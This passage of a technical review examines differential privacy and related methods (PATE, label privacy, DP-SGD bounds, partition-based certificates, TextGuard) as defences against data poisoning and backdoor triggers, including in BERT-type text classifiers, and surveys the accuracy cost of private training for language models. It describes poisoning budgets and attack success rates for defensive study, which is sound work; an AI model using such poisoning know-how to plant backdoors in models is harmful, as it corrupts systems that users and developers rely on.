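4. For the remaining examples, it adds fresh noise to every class's count and takes the winner as the label.
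5. A new model, the student, trains on these labels, and the trainer releases only the student.

Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021) note in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* that a private record can affect at most one teacher. The noise hides that teacher's votes. Razmi and colleagues used 200 teachers and set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images as public data. Many of the attacker's labels therefore never reached the student, which learned only from the teachers' votes.

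PATE worked best without noise, and therefore without a privacy guarantee. With half of the base class patched, the noise-free version gave a better combination of accuracy and attack success than any other method in the study. The threshold for agreement among the teachers had the largest effect. For CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues set it at 180 of the 200 votes. This removed many patched images, because the teachers disagreed about them, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding noise to the final vote also reduced attack success, but it lowered accuracy sharply. Even with a noise level of 175, nearly as large as the total number of votes, ε was still 4.

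These results support Oprea and Jagielski's view, since the part of PATE that stopped the backdoor was not the part that made it private. Limiting each record to one teacher does not explain the protection either, because each teacher still had poison to learn from. With about 2,000 patched images among 40,000 private ones, each teacher would receive ten on average in its 200 training images. That was too few for the teachers to agree reliably on the attacker's class.

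Separate models offer a clearer advantage when the attacker can poison only some of them. *SafeNet* (2022) has data owners train their own models and combines the predictions by vote. Each poisoned model has only one vote, so the method can in some cases tolerate poison in about 30% of the training data.

### Privacy for the labels only

Label privacy applies the definition of differential privacy to datasets that differ in a single label and treats the inputs as public. Razmi and colleagues expected it to help because the attack depends on wrong labels, so obscuring every label during training should weaken the link between the patch and the target class.

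LP-2ST, one of the two methods they tested, comes from *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021). It builds on randomised response, a survey technique in which respondents give the true answer with a certain probability and otherwise give a different answer at random. With ten classes and ε = 1, plain randomised response would keep only 23% of the labels. LP-2ST therefore trains a first model on part of the data and uses it to narrow the choice of labels for the rest. If it narrows the choice to two classes and the recorded label is one of them, it keeps that label 73% of the time.

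This narrowing can also correct the attacker's labels. When the first model strongly favours one class, the algorithm may use that class regardless of the recorded label. A patched picture that the first model still recognises then gets its true label back. Razmi and colleagues suspect something like this happened, because making the first model's predictions more decisive lowered attack success. With half the class patched and ε = 1, LP-2ST had 78% accuracy and 39% attack success. Without a defence, accuracy was 91.24% and attack success was 98.1%.

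The other method, ALIBI, comes from Malek and colleagues. It writes each label as a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, then adds random noise to every entry. At each training step, it uses Bayes' rule to combine this noisy label with the model's current prediction. At ε = 2 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, more than the gap between 1 and 0, so the model's prediction can outweigh a doubtful label. With ALIBI, accuracy and the larger attack's success fell roughly in proportion.

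All the methods did better when the attacker patched only 10% of the class. The table shows each method's accuracy at the loosest privacy budget that kept attack success to at most 1%.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy budget ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.02% | No guarantee | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 (labels only) | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 s |

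ALIBI was more accurate than DP-SGD and trained in less than half the time, partly because it needs no separate gradient for each example. Its ε gives a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD's because it covers only the label. Label privacy would also probably do little against poison with correct labels, such as *Witches' Brew*, where the attacker hides the manipulation in the image.

### Why the two studies disagree

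Oprea and Jagielski count any rise in the target's loss against the defence, while Razmi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model puts a patched image in the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so noise that makes the model put a patched image in one of the eight classes other than its own and the target lowers attack success, although the prediction is still wrong. The same damage would raise vulnerability in the task with 3s and 5s. Accuracy on ordinary images reflects some of this harm, but as an average it can miss damage to a single class.

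The attacks also differed greatly in strength. Five mislabelled copies did so little to most undefended models that a defence could barely help and could easily do more harm than the attack. Patching half the images in a class almost always worked against an undefended model, so even a noisy defence could make a large difference.

The type of model may also matter. Objective perturbation finds the exact minimum of a convex function, so the poison has its full effect even if a model would otherwise learn it slowly. Razmi and colleagues trained nonlinear networks for a fixed 50 epochs, and noise could keep them from learning the patch in that time. Oprea and Jagielski allow for such an effect. They cite earlier work in which noise added protection beyond clipping in federated learning, and other work in which private training of much larger models helped detect backdoors. They leave the discrepancy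 for future research. An experiment that varied noise and clipping independently on both kinds of model, with the same attack and measures, could resolve much of the discrepancy.

Neither study used text. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) provides some related evidence from language. In its experiments, clipping helped keep a model fine-tuned on sentence pairs from memorising wrong labels, though it helped less when half the labels were wrong. The model was trained with a method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss, and the wrong labels were not tied to a trigger.

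The most direct evidence for text is still Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which tight clipping and weak noise each stopped some attacks without giving useful privacy. Stopping those attacks therefore did not require a privacy guarantee, but clipping cannot be the only source of protection, because noise also stopped some of them.

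## Guarantees against a limited number of poisoned records

A mathematical guarantee, unlike an experiment, covers every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, works out what differential privacy guarantees when the attacker controls k records.

### The bound for one record and for many

The attacker in this analysis knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise a particular run will draw. They may change, add or delete up to k records. A function C measures how far a trained model is from what the attacker wants. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimise the average value of C, J(D) = E[C(A(D))], where A(D) is the model that algorithm A produces from data D. For a backdoor in film reviews, C could be the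 share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model still labels negative, which is 1 minus the attack success rate.

Suppose that C is never negative, that training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, and that the attacker changes one record, turning D into D′. The models whose cost exceeds some level a form a set, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them:

Pr[C(A(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(A(D′)) > a].

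The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral of these probabilities over all a ≥ 0, so integrating both sides gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′), or equivalently J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D). With one poisoned record, the attacker's average cost is therefore at least e^(−ε) times its clean value.

For k records, the attacker can make the changes one at a time, and each change multiplies the lower limit by another e^(−ε). After k changes,

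J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

This is an instance of group privacy, the weaker bound that differential privacy gives when k records change instead of one. Equivalently, an attacker who wants to reduce the cost by a factor of τ must poison at least (ln τ)/ε records.

DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which weakens the result. If the cost is at most C̄, each changed record first subtracts C̄δ and then multiplies by e^(−ε). Repeating this k times gives

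J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s, where s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1).

The lower limit shrinks as the number of poisoned records grows, and unless δ = 0, it eventually reaches zero and the guarantee ends. For a clean cost of 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this happens at 12 poisoned records.

### What the bound would require for text

For each number of poisoned texts that Xu and colleagues used, the table shows how small ε must be for the simpler bound to guarantee that the attacker can at most halve the cost.

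| Dataset | Poisoned texts | Required ε |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 25 | Under 0.028 |
| IMDb | 100 | Under 0.007 |
| DBPedia | 500 | Under 0.0014 |

A guarantee that poisoning can at most halve the cost still allows a strong attack. If a private model trained on clean data correctly labels 90% of negative reviews containing the trigger, poisoning could cut that to 45%, an attack success rate of 55%. Ma, Zhu and Hsu also prove a version for negative costs that is more useful here. If the cost is minus the attack success rate, k poisoned records can multiply that rate by at most e^(kε). At the same budget, 100 poisoned reviews could raise a 10% success rate to at most 20%.

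Privacy budgets this small require a lot of noise. For one pass through 25,000 reviews in batches of 32, with δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 0.007 requires a noise multiplier of about 12, by a rough calculation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a multiplier of only 1 cut BERT's accuracy on IMDb to 72.8%.

At ordinary privacy budgets, the bound guarantees almost nothing. With ε = 1, it allows one poisoned record to raise an attack's success rate from 10% to as much as 27%, and two records to raise it to 74%. With three, the limit exceeds 100%, so the bound gives no protection. Yet Razmi and colleagues kept attack success to at most 1% with ε = 2 and about 500 patched images. The theorem cannot explain that result, or the results Xu and colleagues got with much weaker noise and no stated privacy budget.

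Part of the gap exists because the theorem has to hold for the worst possible data and attack. When Ma, Zhu and Hsu attacked private models, the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. They left open whether a stronger attack or a tighter theorem would close the gap.

### A private model compared with itself

As Oprea and Jagielski noted, the theorem compares only private models, because J(D) is the attacker's cost against a private model trained on clean data. For example, an algorithm that ignores its training data and labels every review at random satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. No amount of poison changes the attacker's average cost against this algorithm, but it misclassifies half of the negative reviews.

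In less extreme cases, noise may raise the share of negative reviews that the model classifies as positive from 10% to 30% before anyone attacks. The theorem limits how much further poison can raise that share. Oprea and Jagielski's measure would count the 20-point increase from noise against the defence, but the theorem does not.

### Certifying a single prediction

A bound on an average also leaves open which predictions a user can trust. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, derive a certificate for each test input separately. The procedure has four steps:

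1. The defender trains many models on the same data with DP-SGD, each with fresh noise and fresh random batches.
2. Every model classifies the test input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.
3. From the votes, the defender calculates a lower confidence limit for the probability of the winning class and an upper limit for the runner-up.
4. The defender searches for the largest number of changed records, called the radius, at which the winner's probability must still exceed the runner-up's.

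The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The group used 1,000 models each for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, with each model trained on 10,000 images. The number of models limits the certificate, because even if all 1,000 agree, the one-sided 99.9% lower confidence limit on the winning class's probability is only about 99.3%.

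Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, give a formula for the radius. They work with the models' average confidence in each class instead of votes. If p₁ is the average confidence in the winning class and p₂ that in the runner-up, the prediction stays the same for any number of poisoned records below

K = (1/2ε) · ln[(p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

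When δ is negligible, a prediction is certified against up to ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε) poisoned records, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up. The factor of 2 is needed because poison can both lower the winner's probability and raise the runner-up's. With probabilities of 90% and 5%, the prediction is certified against one poisoned record at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. Certifying it against 100 would require ε below 0.0145.

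In the formula, a smaller ε raises the number of attackers that can be certified for a given gap between p₁ and p₂, but the stronger noise also makes the models less confident and narrows that gap. In tests on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, Xie and colleagues certified the most attackers, about four, at an ε of about 0.63, with 97% accuracy on clean data.

Certification relies on privacy but also weakens it, because each of the many models uses the data again. Their combined answers therefore have a much larger privacy budget, ε, than a single model's. In one CIFAR-10 example from the same paper, certifying against at most four attackers with 80% confidence brought the total ε to 10.15. This matters only to defenders who have promised privacy as well as protection from poisoning.

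### How many poisoned records share a batch

Group privacy multiplies the privacy budget for one record to cover r poisoned records. A tighter method directly calculates how much r poisoned records can affect each step of DP-SGD. If each record enters a batch with probability q, the probability that at least one of the r records enters is 1 − (1 − q)^r. Liu and colleagues replaced q with this probability, kept the noise multiplier σ unchanged, and summed the privacy loss over all steps. On FashionMNIST, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at a radius of 80, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods.

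*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) found an error in this analysis. The noise must be scaled to the largest change that the poisoned records can make to the sum of gradients. One record can add a vector as long as the clipping norm, but r records in the same batch can add a vector r times that length. Liu and colleagues' proof used the limit for one record even when there were r of them. The corrected theorem divides the noise multiplier by r, so at a radius of 80, a σ of 3 counts as only 0.0375. The 52.21% depends on the faulty step, so it is not a valid guarantee.

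The correction is pessimistic because it treats every batch that contains any poisoned records as if it contained all r of them. With 80 poisoned records among 60,000 and batches of 128, about 16% of batches contain at least one, but only about 1.3% contain two or more. The 2026 paper's main method instead weights each possible number of poisoned records in a batch by its probability.

The method also replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with the privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Each point on the curve implies that the winning class keeps a probability of at least e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) after poisoning, and the certificate uses the point that gives the highest bound. Additions and removals affect the curve differently, so a radius of R requires R + 1 calculations, one for each way of splitting R changes into additions and removals.

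The researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet with σ = 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 128. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with Liu and colleagues' approach. They note that at these settings each step is almost like adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q to one record's contribution. By that approximation, eight epochs on CIFAR-10 with δ = 10⁻⁵ give an ε of about 0.15. If 99% of the models agree on an image, the ordinary group-privacy formula certifies the prediction against 15 changed records, and the direct calculation against 48.

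### Training on disjoint partitions

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) gives a similar certificate without noise or clipping. As in PATE, the defender splits the data into separate parts, here by a fixed rule, and trains a model on each part to vote on the class. Adding or removing one record therefore changes at most one vote. If the winning class leads by more than 2r votes, r such changes cannot alter the prediction. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves on this scheme and also gives certificates that hold with certainty instead of with high probability.

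Picking one of the N models at random satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. For R changed records, the 2026 analysis gives δ = R/N, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of poisoned records, whereas the group-privacy bound weakens exponentially.

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 for a prediction with a given level of agreement, assuming all other votes go to the runner-up. The DP-SGD column uses the Gaussian approximation above and ignores the uncertainty from training a limited number of models. The DPA column assumes 100 partitions, as in the 2026 CIFAR-10 experiments.

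| Models that agree | Changed records tolerated, DP-SGD | Changed records tolerated, DPA |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 48 | 48 |
| 90% | 26 | 39 |
| 70% | 10 | 19 |

For the same level of agreement among models, DPA tolerates at least as many changes as DP-SGD. But the models would not agree equally often under the two methods, since a DPA model trains on only 500 of the 50,000 images, without noise, while a DP-SGD model can train on all of them through clipped and noisy gradients. Using more partitions increases DPA's tolerance but weakens the individual models. With DP-SGD, more noise increases the tolerance and more epochs reduce it.

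DPA trains only one model per partition, fewer than a DP-SGD certificate requires. Liu and colleagues object that it requires training to be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model. This excludes many common training set-ups.

### When the attacker also changes the test input

Because a backdoor attack also alters the test input, the 2026 paper certifies predictions against changes to both the training data and the input. It also adds Gaussian noise to the test image and combines the privacy profile of this noise with that of training. This guarantees that a clean image keeps its label even if up to R training records are added or removed and its pixels change slightly. Another version covers small changes to a limited number of training images.

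"Small" here means that the change has a small Euclidean length, a measure that suits a faint pattern on an image but not an inserted phrase. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding noise to word vectors cannot guarantee protection against attacks that insert words.

A text classifier could do without the second guarantee by certifying each incoming text with any trigger left in. A certificate of radius r means that no set of r changes to the training data would alter the prediction. Deleting the attacker's r records is one such set, so the prediction is the same as clean data would have produced for that text. This would be enough against a neutral trigger phrase such as "differential privacy", but not against an optimised trigger that already misleads a clean model.

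### Certificates tested on text

Only the study by Xie and colleagues, among those described here that derive certificates from private training, includes text. They used federated learning to train an LSTM to classify tweets as positive or negative, with 805 Twitter accounts as the participants. Their guarantee covers everything one account contributes, not just one tweet. The attack in their experiments relabelled positive tweets as negative and used no trigger phrase, but the guarantee holds for any attack by the same number of accounts.

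The certificate covered the most attackers at an ε of about 0.22. By the formula above, tolerating two malicious accounts at that ε requires an average confidence of at least 71% in the winning class, and tolerating ten requires almost 99%. None of these studies certified BERT or a similar language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. One obvious obstacle is the computation, since a certificate like Liu and colleagues' would require fine-tuning the model hundreds of times.

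Counting accounts instead of records could still help with text. On MNIST, at an ε of about 0.4, Xie and colleagues certified models against about 12 poisoned images when the guarantee covered individual images. When it covered participants, they certified models against about five attackers, who together held roughly 1,250 images. If 100 poisoned reviews came from three accounts, a guarantee for accounts would have to cover only three changes, though an attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

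DPA applies to text without modification, but the partitions become small. Even when all the models agree, certifying a prediction against as many poisoned texts as Xu and colleagues used in their experiments would require at least 201 partitions for IMDb, 1,001 for DBPedia and 51 for TREC. Each model would then train on about 124 reviews, 559 encyclopedia entries or 107 questions. DBPedia looks the most feasible of the three because each model would still have about 40 examples per topic.

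Pei and colleagues compared DPA and a related method, bagging, with their own method on three text datasets. The two older methods gave a useful guarantee only when the attacker had poisoned a very small share of the texts, such as less than 1%. Partitioning may still weaken attacks when it can't provide a guarantee. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared several defences against backdoors planted in text models using correctly labelled poisoned texts, and a variant of DPA worked best. Its main drawback was that it required training many models.

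TextGuard divides words, instead of records, into m groups, using a hash function that always assigns the same word to the same group. Each model trains on one group's words from all the texts, with the original labels, and the models vote. A two-word trigger can reach at most two groups, however many texts the attacker has poisoned. With nine groups, the trigger cannot change the result if the other seven models all vote for the correct class. TextGuard also sorts the words within each group so an attacker cannot use word order as a trigger.

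This certificate holds for triggers up to a certain length, whereas the guarantee from differential privacy depends on the number of poisoned records. It is useful against an attacker who can post thousands of reviews but has to rely on a short phrase. However, each model receives only fragments of a text in the wrong order, so it may miss meaning that depends on how words combine, such as "not good". In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) try to derive certificates for language models against backdoors from a distribution over the model's weights.

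## The accuracy cost of private training for language models

A certificate against poisoning requires enough noise to meet a stated privacy budget, which is far more than Xu and colleagues needed to stop attacks on IMDb and DBPedia. Research on private language models shows how much such noise reduces accuracy. Most of these studies involved no backdoor, so they don't test whether the defence works.

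### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping biases the average gradient. Suppose nine common reviews each push a parameter up with a force of 1, and one unusual review pushes it down with a force of 9. The forces cancel, so ordinary training does not change the parameter. With a clipping norm of 1, the unusual review's force shrinks to 1, and the average becomes 0.8 in favour of the common reviews. Training then fits the common reviews more closely and the unusual one less. More data in the same proportions would not correct this, because the average would stay the same. The bias protects the model if the unusual review is poisoned, but makes it worse if the review is genuine.

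Noise is a second source of accuracy loss. The noise vector's length grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters and shrinks when divided by the batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, therefore describe training by the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier σ divided by the batch size when the clipping norm is 1. They consider this ratio a better predictor than σ alone of how well a model will learn.

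The number of parameters only roughly predicts how much noise harms a model. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to every parameter raises the loss by about ½s² times the sum of the loss's curvature over all directions. Directions that barely affect the loss add little to this sum, so the increase is not necessarily ten times as large for a model with ten times as many parameters.

Together, clipping and noise suppress the influence of rare examples. The gradients from many examples of a common pattern point in the same direction, so their sum stands out from the noise. A rare pattern contributes few gradients, and clipping shortens each one. Neither step distinguishes a rare but legitimate pattern from a backdoor.

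### Fine-tuning with a privacy budget

In 2021, the choice of network seemed to be the main way to limit the loss of accuracy. In *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-Off in Differentially Private Hierarchical Text Classification*, Wunderlich, Bernau and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of text classifier. They preferred transformers such as BERT for large sets of long texts and convolutional networks for small sets of short texts. Later researchers have mostly kept the pretrained transformer and changed which of its parameters they train.

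In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained only the last three layers of BERT, or 7.6 million of its 109 million parameters, which makes the noise vector nearly four times shorter than training the whole model would. They used 26,994 online comments labelled for hate speech for training and another 5,785 for testing. Test accuracy was 80.7% with ordinary training, 78.7% with private training at ε = 9 and 77.2% at ε = 0.5. These accuracy figures understate the loss, because a program that labelled every comment harmless would score 71.6%. The share of hate speech that the model detected fell from 62.3% with ordinary training to 46.9% at ε = 9 and 37.1% at ε = 0.5.

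Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference, compared several ways of training fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, built from two narrow matrices. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted between frozen layers. The paper's own method restricts training to a few directions:

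1. It fine-tunes the whole model for one epoch and records the parameters at intervals.
2. From these records it extracts the 32 directions in which the parameters moved most (64 for the largest dataset).
3. In the main training run, it reduces each example's gradient to its components along those directions, clips the result and adds noise to these few numbers only.
4. It converts the noisy result back into an update for the full model.

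This makes the noise vector about 2,000 times shorter at the same σ for RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4, followed by accuracy at ε = 1 where the group measured both. SST-2, like IMDb, consists of film reviews. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

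| Training | SST-2 | IMDb | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all parameters | 95.1% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Private, all parameters | 75.9%, 75.0% | 78.9%, 77.5% | 60.0%, 58.5% | 33.5%, 32.2% |
| Private, LoRA | 88.8%, 86.9% | 88.9%, 83.9% | 80.5%, 78.1% | 43.3%, 34.2% |
| Private, adapters | 89.1%, 86.2% | 87.5%, 69.5% | 80.6%, 78.2% | 75.7%, 72.4% |
| Subspace, main results | 93.2%, 93.3% | 93.5%, 92.9% | 92.1%, 92.1% | 86.8%, 86.5% |
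| Subspace, noise in both stages (ε = 4) | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| Subspace from the other review dataset (ε = 4) | 90.1% | 90.9% | – | – |

In the main results, private training barely lowers accuracy, but this appears to depend on finding the directions without noise. When the group split a total ε of 4 between the two stages, accuracy on MNLI fell almost to the 33% expected from guessing. The fairest figures are in the last row, where the directions came from a different dataset that could be public. There, private training lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on SST-2 and 3.3 on IMDb, and the method beat the best alternative by only one or two points.

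The distinction also matters for poisoning because an attacker can influence which directions the second stage uses if the first stage trains without noise on untrusted data. Directions from a trusted dataset might leave out the one that strengthens a trigger, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

Private training of all the parameters can do much better than it did here. The group used batches of 32, which are small for private training, and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁴ for every standard private method, 25 times the rate Zhu and colleagues used for ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa.

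*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) ranks the methods differently. Du and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without privacy, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, and two methods that train even fewer parameters came close. With privacy, full fine-tuning and LoRA performed best. Prefix-tuning, which trains only a set of vectors placed before the text at each layer, got much worse, especially on the larger model. Du and colleagues suggest that prefix-tuning depends so heavily on its few parameters that noise in them does disproportionate harm. If so, training fewer parameters helps only when the model can tolerate noise in the parameters being trained.

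One of their tests resembles poisoning. They added about 92 copies of a sentence containing a secret code to the training set, making up 0.25% of it. After ordinary full fine-tuning, GPT-2 could reproduce the code when given the start of the sentence. Private training greatly reduced this memorisation even at ε = 50, where the formal guarantee gives little protection. The copies' share of the data was similar to that of the poisoned reviews in Xu and colleagues' IMDb experiment, but repeating a string is a different task from learning a trigger that changes a label.

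### Why batches and datasets have to be large

At a fixed noise multiplier σ, doubling the batch size halves the noise in the average gradient. It also uses each record twice as often, so keeping the same ε eventually requires a larger σ. McKenna and colleagues found that increasing the batch size, dataset size or ε alone brings diminishing returns, while increasing the batch size together with either ε or the dataset size keeps reducing the noise.

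A rough calculation shows how much a small dataset limits private training. Suppose a developer trains all of BERT on 25,000 film reviews for 100 steps, using every review at every step. With ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ must be about 11. Even after averaging, the noise vector is about 4.5 times as long as the clipping norm. The batch already contains every review, so the developer has to train fewer parameters, take fewer steps, find more data or accept a larger ε.

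To measure these trade-offs, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, with a clipping norm of 1. They used the results to fit scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. The best model for a given amount of computation was typically at least ten times smaller than under ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, it had about 100 million parameters instead of about 10 billion. With 100 million training records and ε = 1, more computation stopped reducing the loss after about 10²⁰ operations.

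The accuracy cost remains even when ε is too large to give useful privacy. At ε = 1,000, the best balance between model size and training text was still closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to that of ordinary training. A defender who gives up the privacy guarantee but keeps moderate noise may therefore still need larger batches and a smaller model. These results are for pretraining, and the group left fine-tuning for future work.

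### VaultGemma

Early in 2025, McKenna and colleagues noted that the largest privately trained models had hundreds of millions of parameters. Later that year, Google released a 1-billion-parameter model, described in *VaultGemma* (2025). Google used a version of the scaling laws to plan the training, and the final loss was within 1% of their prediction. The model trained for 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence.

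By these figures, the length of the noise vector in the average gradient is only about 0.04 times the clipping norm. The noise is this small because the batch is huge, even though the model has nine times as many parameters as BERT. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly 53,000 per parameter, compared with the 20 per parameter usually recommended for ordinary training.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, ordinary training | GPT-2 1.5B, ordinary training |
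|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so private training may not account for the whole difference. The largest loss, more than 28 points, is on trivia, which depends on facts that training texts may mention only a few times.

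Google found no memorised training text in the model, but it did not test for backdoors. Under the privacy guarantee, repeated sequences count as separate records, so if an attacker placed the same text on many web pages, only the weaker bound for groups of records would apply. Most developers fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained without privacy, and private fine-tuning does not remove poison that the model has already learned.

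### Rare facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, directly tested how often a model has to see a fact to learn it under private training. They invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per epoch. They kept the clipping norm at 1 and varied only the noise.

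Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At σ = 0.5 (ε = 30), a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch. At σ = 0.7 (ε = 13) and above, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances. Clipping was the same throughout, so the noise must have caused the difference. GPT-2 with random starting parameters needed more repetitions than the pretrained version and learned nothing at the stricter privacy budgets.

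Noise that stops a model from learning a fact it has seen 900 times might also stop it from learning a trigger from 100 poisoned reviews. But a trigger needs only one association between a phrase and a label, which may be easier to learn than many separate facts. The experiment contained no poisoned data, so it did not test whether the noise blocks triggers.

The group also used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles and checked each claim against the originals. On AI topics that were new to the model, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so there was no measurable gain at ε = 8. On science topics, which overlapped more with the pretraining data, accuracy was only about 2.5 points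 lower with private fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew. This helps explain why starting from a pretrained model reduces the accuracy loss, since the model needs the private data only to learn what is new. At ε = 16, the privately trained model often had lower perplexity on the science topics than the non-private one but made more factual errors, so a good average score can hide the loss of rare information.

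### Who bears the cost

If private training suppresses rare patterns, a model should lose more accuracy on text from people whose language is rare in the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this with 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 hardly affected a sentiment classifier's accuracy on the standard American English tweets but reduced it much more on the African-American English tweets. The task was artificial because they gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed the sentiment, without which the model learned too slowly.

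They examined the cause using MNIST digits, after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with clipping alone and 93% with noise alone. With both (ε = 6.23), it fell to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was still 98%. The rare class had longer gradients, so clipping removed more of them, and what remained was too weak to overcome the noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) similarly finds in theory that groups with longer gradients lose more to clipping and that the model learns their features less well.

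Results for pretrained text models are less uniform. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022), Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to sort blog posts into technology and arts. They grouped the bloggers by age and gender and compared F1 scores for the best-served and worst-served groups. F1 combines how many relevant texts a model finds with how often it is right. The gap between the groups grew from 0.108 with ordinary training to 0.149 at ε of about 9, but was slightly smaller, at 0.136, when ε was about 1. The overall score fell from 0.699 to 0.661 and then 0.648. On British product reviews, the gap grew from 0.018 to 0.037 at the strictest privacy budget.

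Islam and colleagues found that the smallest group did not always lose the most. They measured how reliably BERT ranked toxic comments above harmless ones on a second set of comments labelled for toxicity. At ε = 0.5, this score fell by 0.079 for comments about women and by 0.008 for comments about transgender people, a far smaller group. When they instead compared harmless comments about each group with toxic comments about others, the score fell by 0.067 for women and 0.082 for transgender people. The test set had only 26 toxic comments about transgender people, so the figures for that group are uncertain.

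Part of the difference might come from badly chosen settings. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) examined a claim that the unequal loss arises mainly when developers reuse settings from ordinary training, but its experiments could not confirm it. Hansen and colleagues instead trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-served group. This kept the gap on blogs at or below 0.077 at every privacy budget, but on American product reviews the overall score fell from 0.899 to 0.342 at the strictest budget. The method could also help an attacker, because it would give more weight to poisoned texts attributed to a badly served group, along with the genuine ones.

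### Memory and time

Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a batch as it computes them, but DP-SGD has to measure the length of each example's gradient before adding it. A single gradient for all of BERT takes about 436 megabytes at the usual precision, so storing 32 of them takes about 14 gigabytes. Training only the last three layers reduces this to about 1 gigabyte.

Private training used to take much longer than ordinary training. For an image network with 27 million parameters, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 hours for 30 epochs of ordinary training and around four days for private training. They therefore had time for only one full private run, which limited their search for good settings.

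Newer methods avoid storing the separate gradients. In a standard layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors that training computes anyway, the layer's input and the gradient at its output, so its length is the product of their lengths. A similar formula covers texts of many tokens. Ghost clipping uses these formulas to find the length of each example's gradient, then runs a second backward pass with each example weighted so that its gradient is clipped. Book-keeping, the method Du and colleagues used, avoids the second pass by saving the output gradients from the first. They describe its computing requirements as close to those of ordinary training.

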